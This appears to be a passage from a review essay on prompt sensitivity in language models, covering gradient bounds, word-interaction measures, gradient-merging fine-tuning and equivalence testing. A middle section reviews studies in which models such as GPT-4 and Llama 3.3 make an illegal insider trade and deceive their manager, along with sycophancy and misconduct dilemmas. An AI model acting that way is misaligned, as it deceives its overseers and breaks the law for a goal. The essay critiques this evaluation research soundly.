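Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states of the original and the reworded prompt at some layer. The remaining layers turn a hidden state into the log-probability of the correct answer y. A first-order Taylor expansion, the same approximation that AutoPrompt uses to rank tokens, treats that calculation as linear near $h_0$:

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx g \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

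Here g is the gradient of the log-probability at $h_0$. The dot product equals the length of g times the distance between the two states times the cosine of the angle between g and the shift. A cosine is never larger than 1, so, as far as the linear approximation holds,

$$|\Delta \log \pi| \le \|g\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. If a rewording shifts the hidden state by (3, 4), a distance of 5, the log-probability changes by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5. This equals the bound, 0.5 × 5, and multiplies the probability by about 12. A shift of (4, −3) has the same length, and so the same bound, but it changes the log-probability by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

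Liu and Chu tested eleven models from four series, with up to 4 billion parameters, using the twelve templates from *ProSA*. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but its product with the distance still rose, as it did in every model. They compare this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly move pictures of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, which leaves the bound too high to keep the outputs equal.

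### Problems with the distance argument

A high bound means that the output could change a lot, but doesn't show that it does. The hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B have about 3,000 dimensions, and the cosine between two unrelated directions in that space typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. If the shift from a rewording were unrelated to the gradient, the actual change would be around 2% of the bound.

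The growth of the bound across layers is also weak evidence, because at every layer the bound limits the difference between the same two final outputs. If it held exactly, a higher value in a later layer would just be a looser limit. It doesn't hold exactly, because states 70 units apart may be too far apart for a linear approximation, as tokens often are in AutoPrompt's search.

The distance depends on the length of the vectors. At an angle of 60 degrees, two vectors of length 10 are 10 units apart, and two vectors of length 100 are 100 units apart. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before comparing them. They apparently did not do this for the language models, since the distances there exceed 2, the maximum for two vectors of length 1. Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, so the distance could grow even if the angle between two prompts' vectors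 stayed the same.

They also tested whether the distance causes the sensitivity. At one layer, they replaced a prompt's hidden state with that of an equivalent prompt, which sets the distance at that layer to zero, and let the remaining layers run as usual. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer originally differed by an average of 2.49 between equivalent prompts. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced this difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through reduced the difference to 1.06, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. The difference fell in all eleven models.

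Replacing the states of all tokens would have made the rest of the computation identical and the difference zero. Because some difference remained, the replacement probably covered only part of the prompt, such as its last token. Replacing states at a later layer then leaves fewer layers in which the other tokens can affect the output, so the difference should shrink with depth whatever causes the sensitivity. The experiment confirms that a rewording affects the output through the hidden states, as it must. Shifting a state by the same distance in various directions would better test whether distance matters.

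How far an edit moves the hidden state seems to be a rough guide to how risky the edit is. In most of the models, typing errors in one to three words moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces, punctuation and capitals, and then by synonyms that GPT-5.4 chose. In *Brittlebench*, Claude Opus 4.5, a far larger model, also lost more accuracy to typing errors than to paraphrases.

Liu and Chu also report that the template explains more of the variation in the model's raw token scores than the question does. This doesn't mean that the template has more influence on which answer the model picks, because adding the same amount to every token's raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Several of the templates also end right after the last option, without "Answer:", which makes an option letter a less natural next token.

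### Interactions between words

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models to see which words of a question the answer depends on, and whether a new template changes that. They replaced words in the question and its options with a placeholder token and recorded the log-odds of the correct answer for every combination of visible words.

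An interaction is the part of this score that appears only when all the words in a set S are visible together:

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|}\, v(S')$$

In the sentence "He is a green hand", "green hand" is an idiom for a beginner. Suppose the log-odds of the answer "beginner" are 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible, and 1.5 with both visible. The interaction between the two words is then 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2. Qin and colleagues also calculate a corresponding value for sets in which any one word is enough, such as "terrible" and "awful" in a bad review.

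Their five templates differ only in capitals, colons and the punctuation after option letters. One question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. When they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the model's answer changed from dogs, which is correct, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed (0.62 to 0.61), but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model apparently still linked the question to egg-laying but no longer linked the negation to the right animal.

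When a change of template altered the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed their sign. Most of the others more than doubled or fell by more than half, and only 3% to 7% stayed similar. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed this much in the individual cases that Qin and colleagues examined. An accuracy score or a flip rate would not detect these changes.

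It is harder to tell whether these interactions matter. They come from the model's outputs on prompts with missing words, not from its hidden states, so they describe its behavior on damaged text that users rarely send. They always add up to the model's actual score, but so would interactions computed from any table of scores, because there is one for each combination of visible words. The strongest 3% to 5% of the interactions reproduce the scores closely, which is better evidence that they describe something real.

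Some of the instability may also come from the formula, which adds and subtracts $2^k$ scores to compute an interaction among $k$ words. If a new template shifted every score by an independent random amount, an interaction between two words would vary twice as much as a single score, and one among ten words would vary 32 times as much. Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable. Their measure divides each change by the size of the interaction, which may offset some of this effect.

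These problems affect comparisons between models less, since the same formula applies to all of them. Interactions were more stable in larger models than in smaller ones of the same series, and in nearly all instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. They were less stable in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, perhaps because a new template can send the same words to different parts of the network. Adding one demonstration made interactions considerably more stable, even though the formatting edit then appeared in more places. Further demonstrations helped less. Models with more stable interactions also tended to give the same answer across templates.

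### Templates that suit some questions and not others

In the University of Potsdam master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) estimated how much of the sensitivity comes from templates that help on some questions and hurt on others, then tried to reduce it by training.

His measure compares two ranges. The local range is the best score minus the worst for each question, averaged over questions. The global range is the usual performance spread between templates. Suppose exactly one of two templates gets the right answer on 20 of 100 questions, and the same template is right on 15 of those 20. The local range is then 20 points and the global range is 10, so the share of the local range that no fixed ranking of templates can explain is 1 − 10/20, or 50%.

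This share averaged 54% over four models and eleven test datasets, ranging from 41% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-0.6B. It was only about 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on most questions. The 54% is a ratio of ranges, although Sadrieh describes it as a share of variability, so it isn't comparable with the variance shares in *Brittlebench*. It still suggests that much of the sensitivity would remain after finding the best template for a dataset.

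### Conflicting gradients

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune a model on several phrasings of each example. Each phrasing produces its own gradient, which indicates how each parameter should change, and standard training averages these gradients. Sadrieh found that in Llama-3.2-1B, for 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced gradients with opposite signs. Averaging shortened the gradient by about a fifth.

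If the signs were random, about 94% of parameters would show at least one conflict across five phrasings. The observed figure was 57%, so the phrasings agreed much more than chance would predict. Gradients from different questions also conflict in ordinary training, and comparing the two conflict rates would show whether rewording is an unusual source of conflict.

Sadrieh adapted a method called TIES, which other researchers had developed for combining separately trained models. His version, Prompt-TIES, merges the gradients from different phrasings in three steps:

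1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries with that sign.

Here is how it would treat three parameters, given gradients from three phrasings:

| Parameter | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Phrasing C | Plain average | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
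| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.03 (set to zero) | −0.8 | −0.09 | −0.80 |

For the second parameter, the total is 0.3, so the method drops phrasing C and averages 0.6 and 0.3. A plain average would have nearly cancelled the update. For the third parameter, one phrasing determines the whole update because its entry is the largest. The merge therefore doesn't always follow the majority. A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes 20% of the entries at random instead of the smallest ones.

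### Merging compared with more paraphrases

Sadrieh trained on 48 datasets with human-written templates and tested on eleven datasets with tasks that the models had not seen in training. The main score, Rouge-L, measures word overlap between the model's written answer and the correct one. For every question that a model could solve under at least one template, he calculated the variance of its scores across templates. The table shows the results for the two small models, whose weights he trained in full:

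| Training | Llama-3.2-1B, score | Llama-3.2-1B, variance | Qwen3-0.6B, score | Qwen3-0.6B, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 48.1 | 0.149 | 52.1 | 0.133 |
| Several templates, shuffled | 52.2 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 0.124 |
| Several templates, same batch | 50.4 | 0.119 | 54.7 | 0.111 |
| Same batch, Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 0.067 | 54.1 | 0.056 |

The last two rows show the effect of merging, because both put all phrasings of an example into the same batch. Merging reduced the variance by 44% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, and the average score fell by about half a point. Training on more templates in shuffled order gave higher scores but reduced the variance by only 23% for Llama and 7% for Qwen compared with a single template.

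The multi-template runs also took several times as many training steps as the single-template runs, so the extra training may explain some of their higher scores. Sadrieh reports that longer training did not help in early tests. Adding templates generally raised scores and lowered the variance, though each addition helped less than the one before. No method of picking a single template did as well as training on several.

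The benefit of merging largely disappears under likelihood scoring, where Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by only 11% for Llama and 2% for Qwen compared with plain averaging. Sadrieh argues that likelihood scoring can hide sensitivity in capable models, whose scores are near the maximum. That can't explain the result for Llama-3.2-1B, which scored about 49% and had a higher variance under likelihood scoring than under Rouge-L. Merging may mainly have made the form of the written answers more consistent, which is useful in practice but doesn't make the model's choice of answer more stable.

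He also looked at six questions on which the model trained on shuffled templates had been especially inconsistent. With Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, though one of those answers was wrong. He had picked these questions because the other model was inconsistent on them, so almost any model would probably have looked more stable.

Merging didn't consistently help the two 8B models. With Prompt-TIES, the variance fell from 0.034 to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose slightly for Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh trained these models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and he suspects that LoRA gradients can't be merged one parameter at a time. But he used LoRA only on the larger models and full training only on the smaller ones, so model size could equally be the cause. His significance tests resample the test questions,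 so they don't measure how much the results would vary if he repeated the training.

### Training for similar outputs or hidden states

Other training methods penalize a model for treating phrasings of the same example differently. One of them, PPCL, penalizes differences between the output probabilities for two phrasings. In Sadrieh's tests, it gave the lowest variance of any method on Llama-3.1-8B (0.022) but the highest on both Qwen models. On the Llama models, it made outputs more consistent for familiar tasks and templates, but this advantage disappeared on new ones.

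CoIN is relevant to the argument about distance because it trains a model to give phrasings of the same question similar hidden states and different questions dissimilar ones. The original version compares the states at the last token of the answer. Sadrieh also tried comparing them at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer.

That change had the intended effect on the hidden states of the two small models. The cosine similarity between phrasings of the same question, minus the similarity between different questions, rose from 0.21 to 0.61 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 for Qwen3-0.6B. However, the variance across templates stayed the same or rose slightly, and Qwen's average score fell by 4.4 points.

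If distance between hidden states were the main cause of prompt sensitivity, bringing equivalent prompts this much closer should have helped. The test is not decisive, because CoIN changes angles relative to other questions, not absolute distances. But the result is compatible with the Taylor approximation, in which a small shift along the gradient can change the answer more than a large shift perpendicular to it. The gap was also positive, from 0.02 to 0.26, in all the models trained without CoIN, so they too grouped equivalent prompts together to some extent.

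## Rewording tests of honesty, sycophancy and misconduct

Researchers also use prompts to test conduct, such as whether a model lies, flatters the user or breaks the law to finish a task. Many of these tests have no answer key. The result is a rate, such as the share of runs in which the model lied, and it may come from one scenario in one wording. Averaging over the hundreds of questions in a benchmark partly cancels the effects of wording on individual questions, which isn't possible with a single scenario.

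### The insider-trading scenario

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published one of the best-known scenarios in 2023, in which a language model manages a stock portfolio for a fictional firm. In *AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading*, Schneier describes the three pressures on the model: its manager wants better results, its search for safe trades fails, and a colleague predicts a market downturn. Another employee then gives the model an inside tip and says management would not approve of using it. GPT-4 was willing to trade on the tip and deceive its manager about it.

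In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) of Aithos, a research foundation in Amsterdam, tested whether rewording this scenario changes how often models make the illegal trade. Their longer account, Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, lists 36 versions. Some change only the name of the AI agent, its manager, the firm or the stock, while others change the formatting, the sentences or the whole text. The researchers ran each version 300 times on seven models at a temperature of 0.7.

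Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never made the trade. The other four models did. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates was 88.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B, about 71 for both Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V3.1, and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B.

The best-controlled comparison changes only the firm's name. Llama 3.3 made the trade in 77.3% of runs for WhiteStone Inc (the original name), 53.0% for Granite Capital, 43.0% for Meridian Partners and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs, the standard error of each rate is at most 2.9 points. Six repeats of the original prompt, 300 runs each, differed by only 3 to 10 points, so chance can't explain the 45-point gap between Phoenix and Meridian.

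The full rewrites are weaker evidence because they also change facts. In one, the stock's loss grows from 7% to 8%, and a "surprise merger announcement" becomes "a major acquisition tomorrow". The new wording adds a deadline and may make the company the buyer, and a buyer's share price often doesn't rise on such news.

The reported figures also conflict. A later paper, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), reports 27,000 reworded runs for the three models that never traded, which implies 30 versions per model instead of 36. It also attributes Llama's 0% rate to a change of company name, but the lowest rate for those changes in the earlier account is 43%. Both accounts give the same 88.7-point range, so the 0% probably belongs to another kind of edit.

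### Average conduct and single runs

Sampling noise affects these results too. If a prompt leads to the trade with probability p, two runs of it disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 35% for WhiteStone and 49% for Meridian. For one run of each of two prompts, the probability of disagreement is

$$p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) + (p_1-p_2)^2$$

The first two terms add up to the average disagreement between repeats of the same prompt, here 42%. The last term, 0.343² or about 12%, is due to rewording. A single WhiteStone run and a single Meridian run therefore disagree 54% of the time, and most of this disagreement would occur without any edit. A shift of 34 points in average conduct is large, but someone who ran each version once could easily miss it.

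Runs can also disagree when wording has no effect on a model's average conduct. If a model makes the trade in half of its runs under every wording, any two runs will disagree half the time. Only repeated runs of each wording can distinguish this model from one that always trades under some wordings and never under others.

### Longer and shorter versions

All four models that traded did so more often with the published prompt than on average across the rewordings. A follow-up by Aithos, *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, tested 200 more rewordings in four length classes, with 100 runs of each. Llama 3.3 made the trade in over 85% of runs with the published prompt but 1% with the shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in 0% of runs with much shorter versions and about 30% with slightly shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade in these tests.

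The proposed explanation is that newer models were trained on the published scenario and learned to imitate its misconduct. Other results fit this explanation poorly. Rates were also high for reworded prompts of about the original length, and Llama 2, which Meta released before the scenario was published, traded more often as the prompt approached that length. A much shorter prompt has less room for the three pressures, and Scheurer and colleagues found that the amount of pressure affects the rate. Some short versions may therefore have put less pressure on the models. Checking that each short version kept all three pressures would help separate the two explanations.

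To avoid relying on the published wording, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) rewrites the scenario for its deception experiments and uses 24 versions with different names and phrasing.

### Three new dilemmas

The three models that never traded may be firmly disposed against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognize this scenario. Libert and colleagues could not tell which, so they wrote three new dilemmas and tested nine models, most of them newer (Llama 3.3 was in both experiments). In the first dilemma, an agent must decide whether to stop a chemical leak before the legal review its instructions require. In the second, an agent can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asks about a financial firm's data policy, and the agent can answer directly but is instructed to prefer sending a link.

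Each dilemma had five paraphrases and five levels of severity, with 100 runs of every combination. This time the paraphrases kept all the numbers the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a given action 99 points more often with one paraphrase than with another at the same severity level. The largest difference for GPT-5.4 was 97 points, and only Mistral Large's was below 50.

These are the worst cases among 15 sets of five paraphrases, so typical differences are smaller. Still, chance alone would produce an average gap of only about 12 points within one set, even for a model that acts half the time. Newer models can therefore change their conduct greatly when someone rewrites a scenario. However, the dilemmas were meant to be close calls between two defensible options, and a model without a strong preference is easier to tip either way.

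Libert and colleagues measure decisiveness as 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the action rate averaged over paraphrases. They interpret low scores on the data-policy dilemma as a sign that the same prompt produces opposite decisions about half the time, but low scores can also result from decisions that differ between paraphrases. A model that always discloses the policy under two paraphrases and never under the other three has an average rate of 40% and a decisiveness of 0.04, even though repeating any one prompt always gives the same decision.

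Their separate stability score makes it possible to estimate each part. For Llama 3.3 on this dilemma, the two scores imply that repeated runs of one prompt disagree about 34% of the time, compared with about 42% for runs with randomly chosen paraphrases. Most of the inconsistency in this case therefore comes from rerunning the same prompt.

### Flattery and the user's cues

Sycophancy is harder to test with rewordings, because the user's tone is part of what a sycophantic model responds to. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models eight versions of each request for advice or judgment. One was neutral, and others added confidence, distress, a request for reassurance or a claim that other people agreed. They report how often the model sides with the user under the neutral version and the share of pairs of versions that get different verdicts.

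Like a flip rate, the second number doesn't measure whether the behavior is good, since a model that sides with the user in all eight versions scores 0. If one version differs from the other seven, 7 of the 28 pairs disagree and the score is 0.25. On open-ended advice, the models often sided with the user in every version. But several changed their verdicts more on statements containing unsupported assumptions. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more agreeable, and telling them to judge independently tended to make them less so.

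These cues change the meaning of the prompt. Giving in when the user asks for reassurance is sycophancy, while a change caused by rephrasing the same request is closer to noise in the test. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares the two using three more paraphrases of each kind of pressure. On a log-odds scale, the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of the same kind. The two strongest kinds stood out clearly, but the order of the weaker ones was only partly clear.

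### Twenty-six variations on three tests

In July 2026, participants in ARENA, a training program for AI safety research, spent five days testing a wider range of edits. They gave 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, three tests covering honesty, attempts to persuade the user and sycophancy. GPT-4o mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, with changes ranging from typing errors and formatting to tone and framing. Other language models scored the responses.

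More capable models were not clearly more stable, and deeper edits did not clearly have larger effects. Only hypothetical framing had a consistent effect, raising sycophancy scores. The increase was smaller in more capable models, but the older Llama models account for much of that trend. Hypothetical framing also changes what the user is asking, so a model may reasonably be less critical of a plan that nobody intends to carry out.

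The honesty and persuasion tests used two base prompts each, and the sycophancy test used three. Two prompts are too few to measure a model's honesty in general, and many scores were already so close to 0 or 1 that an edit could barely push them further in that direction. Finding no trend is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The participants ran each base prompt 20 times but each variation only four times. This doesn't bias the average change, so it can't explain the result for hypothetical framing. But they also compared the size of each change, regardless of direction, with the change when the same prompt was repeated. An average of four runs varies more than an average of 20, so a variation will appear to change the score even if it has no effect.

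Whether this inflates the apparent effect depends on how they calculated the change for the repeated prompt, which their description leaves open. The table gives the average gap that chance alone would produce, as a multiple of the standard deviation of a single run:

| Comparison | Average gap from chance |
|---|---|
| Four runs of a variation with 20 of the base prompt | 0.44 |
| Ten runs of the base prompt with the other ten | 0.36 |
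| One run of the base prompt with the other 19 | 0.82 |
| Four runs of the base prompt with the other 16 | 0.45 |

Splitting the 20 runs in half would make rewording appear to have an effect even when it had none, and using single runs would hide some real effects. Comparing random groups of four runs with the remaining 16 would be almost exactly fair.

The noise is also large in absolute terms. If a model is honest in 80% of runs, the standard deviation of one run is 0.4, and chance alone moves the rate for one base prompt by an average of 17 points. Changes after rewording exceeded changes between repeats for almost all the models in the sycophancy test and, less clearly, for most of them in the other two tests. This suggests that rewording has a real effect, but its size is uncertain without a fair comparison.

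### Choosing genes and answering medical questions

Similar claims appear in studies of professional uses. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of 127 genes whose activity might differ between two kinds of tissue sample, and asked for the 20 most likely to show a real difference. Riasat ran two versions of the prompt ten times each at temperature zero and reports almost no variation between repeats.

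Between the two versions, however, GPT-5.2's lists shared 17 genes, Gemini's shared three and Claude's shared all 20. Riasat reports these as Jaccard similarities of 0.74, 0.08 and 1.00, the number of shared genes divided by the number of distinct genes across both lists. These results are the opposite extreme from Llama's trades, because repeated runs agree and only the prompt changes the lists.

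The two prompts also give different instructions. One tells the model to use both the size of each difference and its statistical significance, while the other tells it to rank primarily by size and use significance only to break ties. Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent but acknowledges the change in emphasis.

Gemini may have followed the second instruction correctly. In an almost identical version of the first task, its list matched a ranking by significance alone. Two unrelated rankings of 127 genes would share about three of their top 20, so an overlap of three is plausible if size and significance are nearly unrelated in this table. Sorting the table by size would show whether Gemini followed the second instruction.

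Claude's perfect agreement is no better evidence of reliability, because in another ranking test on the same data, all 20 gene names it gave were missing from the table.

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset. With the original questions, 98% to 99% of responses were valid. That share fell to about 96% after word substitutions and to 93–95% after changes to sentence structure.

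Alkaeed's conclusion calls this a fall in accuracy, but the study measured the share of valid responses, which it warns may be clinically wrong. The drop is about five questions in 100. Some substitutions also changed the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope". In one worked example, a diagnosis changes from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs, but the results don't show how often that happens. The results only weakly support the abstract's warning about dangerous advice.

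### Claims about a model's character

The finding that Llama 3.3 commits insider trading 77% of the time applies to one prompt and one temperature. Changing the firm's name moves the rate to 43% or 88%. With the original prompt, raising the temperature from zero to 0.6 increased DeepSeek V3.1's rate from 5.3% to 53.3%. A claim that a model is honest or law-abiding covers many situations and wordings, so it needs evidence from many of each.

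Some comparisons hold when the prompt is reworded. Claude Sonnet 4 made the illegal trade less often than Llama 3.3 on average, and its rate was zero in every tested version. That supports a comparison of the two models in this scenario, but a model's behavior can differ in another. In tests by Libert and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for overall consistency on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy.

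Consistency alone doesn't establish a virtue such as openness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave customers the data policy in nearly every run, at every level of severity and under every paraphrase. It sometimes insisted on giving the details even when the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online. The model was insensitive to wording, as an honest agent should be, but also to whether the information was correct.

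Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models may not yet be the kind of thing that can have aligned values. Their results don't support so general a claim, because four of the nine models scored at least 0.98 on the chemical leak, where they behaved consistently and changed course when the instructions clearly called for it. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a model can have a stable disposition in one kind of situation and lack one in another.

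## When a prompt edit counts as an intervention

When changing a firm's name in the prompt changes how often a model breaks the law, researchers can interpret the result in three ways. Some treat it as noise. They regard equivalent wordings as interchangeable samples from a large pool and think a study should average over them. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) recommends this kind of averaging for developers reporting a new model's performance.

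Others treat the edit as an intervention, a deliberate change to the input with an effect of its own. Riasat found that some models' gene lists stayed the same when she repeated a prompt but changed when she reworded it, and suggests that phrasing can be an "implicit decision variable". Hua and colleagues hold a third view, that most of the apparent effects arise because graders miss correct answers that take an unexpected form.

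These views conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different quantities.

### Defining the effect

Suppose a researcher edits a prompt x to get x′ and keeps the model, the question, the sampling settings and the grader the same. If Y is the outcome of a run, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = E[Y \mid x'] - E[Y \mid x]$$

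where E is the average over repeated runs. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment with and without a drug, so trials compare groups. With a language model, a researcher can run both prompts from the same starting state as often as the budget allows. The effect of one particular edit is therefore measurable and repeatable, and in that sense it isn't noise. It becomes noise when the researcher wants to know something more general, such as which of two models is better, and chose the wording arbitrarily.

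The scoring objection concerns Y, which depends on the grader as well as the model. If an edit changes only the form of the answer and the grader rejects the new form, the edit does affect Y, but not which answer the model chose. Grading by meaning removes many, but not all, of these effects.

### One edit, several changes

Even a well-measured effect may not come from the feature the experimenter attributes it to. Mizrahi and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, which of two words has more letters. Putting quotation marks around the words lowered its accuracy from 60% to 14%. But when the question was which word is shorter, the same edit raised accuracy from 39% to 73%.

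The quotation marks could have mattered for several reasons. They signal that the question is about the words themselves, not their meaning. They make the prompt longer. They also usually change the tokens, because many tokenizers encode a word differently after a quotation mark than after a space. Token boundaries may affect how the model answers a question about letters. The model might also copy the marks into its answer, which a strict grader could reject. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

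Most edits change more than one property of a prompt. Adding "please" makes a request more polite but also moves every later token back one or more positions, and a synonym may be rarer than the original word or split into more tokens. To attribute an effect to politeness, a researcher needs a comparison prompt with a neutral word in the same place.

The effect of an edit also depends on the rest of the prompt, so adding typing errors, for example, has no single effect on accuracy, even for one model and one benchmark. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to MMLU questions and tested Qwen3-8B. Adding a second edit usually lowered accuracy further, and some pairs lowered it by as much as 45%. The order of the edits also mattered, since adding typing errors and then splitting words can produce a different text from splitting the words first.

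### Showing that an edit is neutral

Someone who calls an edit mere formatting is predicting that it will have almost no effect on a particular outcome for a particular model and task. That prediction may hold for one model but not another. In instructions to write a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Averaging the two results would give a gain of 9 points, which would misstate the effect on both models.

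Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that a prompt edit is neutral, though researchers often conclude that it does. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, in discussing models shrunk to save memory, that no difference is detectable if the evaluation is small enough.

Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that an effect is large enough to matter, and the researcher needs evidence to reject it. The researcher first chooses a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then runs two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the hypothesis that the true effect is at least m, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is at most −m. If both are rejected, the researcher concludes that the effect lies between −m and m. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies in that range.

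Suppose a researcher compares two templates on 400 questions. The model gets 22 questions right only under the original template and 18 right only under the edited one, so accuracy differs by one point. The difference isn't significant by McNemar's test, because a fair coin often splits 40 flips this unevenly. The standard error is about 1.6 points, which gives a 90% interval from −1.6 to 3.6. That interval extends past an equivalence margin of 3 points, so the researcher can't claim the templates are equivalent. With 1,600 questions and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between −0.3 and 2.3, and the researcher could claim equivalence.

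Large samples can cause the opposite problem by making tiny differences statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026) compares scores on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzles, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. McNemar's test detected a difference for four models, but none of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, so the two languages counted as equivalent.

The result depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 10 points, most of the format effects found in GPT-4.1 would count as neutral. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies a margin of 5 points by noting that the groups of models it compares are 30 to 48 points apart. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically differ by more than that. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports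 the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one, which would be 3.6 points in the 400-question example.

An equivalence test also covers only what the study varied. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that a system built on GPT-5.3 matches GPT-5.2 within 5 points. According to the paper, this result comes from a single run at temperature zero, and the intervals don't account for the effects of paraphrasing the prompt or reordering the demonstrations.

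An edit can also pass the test even when many answers flip, as 160 do in the 1,600-question version of the example. A better test for someone who relies on individual answers would first measure how often answers flip when the same prompt is repeated, then set a margin for the flip rate.

### The same edits for people and models

An edit usually counts as meaning-preserving if a competent reader would judge it so, but few studies check how readers respond. For *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), Li, Papay and Klinger gave people and models the same edited instructions. They tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on labeling tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is, and collected 100 answers from each model for every combination of text and instruction wording.

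For two of the tasks, they also recruited ten people per combination, using the original instruction and nine edited ones. Each participant saw only one wording per task. The table shows how far the answers moved from those given with the original instruction, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions:

| Task and edit | Five models | People | Significant for people? |
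|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: one conjunction changed | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 | no |
| Offensiveness: label order reversed | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 | yes |
| Offensiveness: typing errors in labels | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 | no |
| Offensiveness: different number of labels | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 | yes |
| Emotion: label order shuffled | 0.12–0.25 | 0.29 | no |
| Emotion: typing errors in labels | 0.14–0.35 | 0.34 | yes |
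| Emotion: synonyms for labels | 0.35–0.48 | 0.44 | yes |
| Emotion: request to be careful | 0.04–0.09 | 0.34 | yes |

The figures for people look high because ten answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution. Even a changed conjunction produced 0.31, so most of that is probably sampling noise. The important comparison is the variation between edits, which is much smaller for people (a standard deviation of 0.03) than for models (0.14).

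People and models both reacted to changed label sets, which is reasonable because new labels change the question. Li, Papay and Klinger conclude that typing errors and reversed label order affect people less than models, but people's answers still changed significantly when the offensiveness labels were in reverse order and when the emotion labels contained typing errors.

Some of the significant results may be due to chance. The researchers ran 18 tests, and about one in 20 would be significant at the 5% level even if no edit had any effect. The tests also treat all ratings as independent, although each participant rated about 20 texts. A few strict raters in one group could therefore create a difference that looks like an effect of the wording.

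The request to be careful barely changed the models' answers but changed people's significantly, so an edit can be neutral for a model but not for a person. Human data can still help interpret a change in a model's answers. If people's answers also change, the edit may have changed the question, and the model's sensitivity may not be a defect.

### Best, average or worst prompt

If equivalent prompts give different scores, a researcher has to decide which score to report. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Their study covers about 6.5 million answers from 20 models on 39 tasks. Sixteen of the models are open, with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, and four are from OpenAI.

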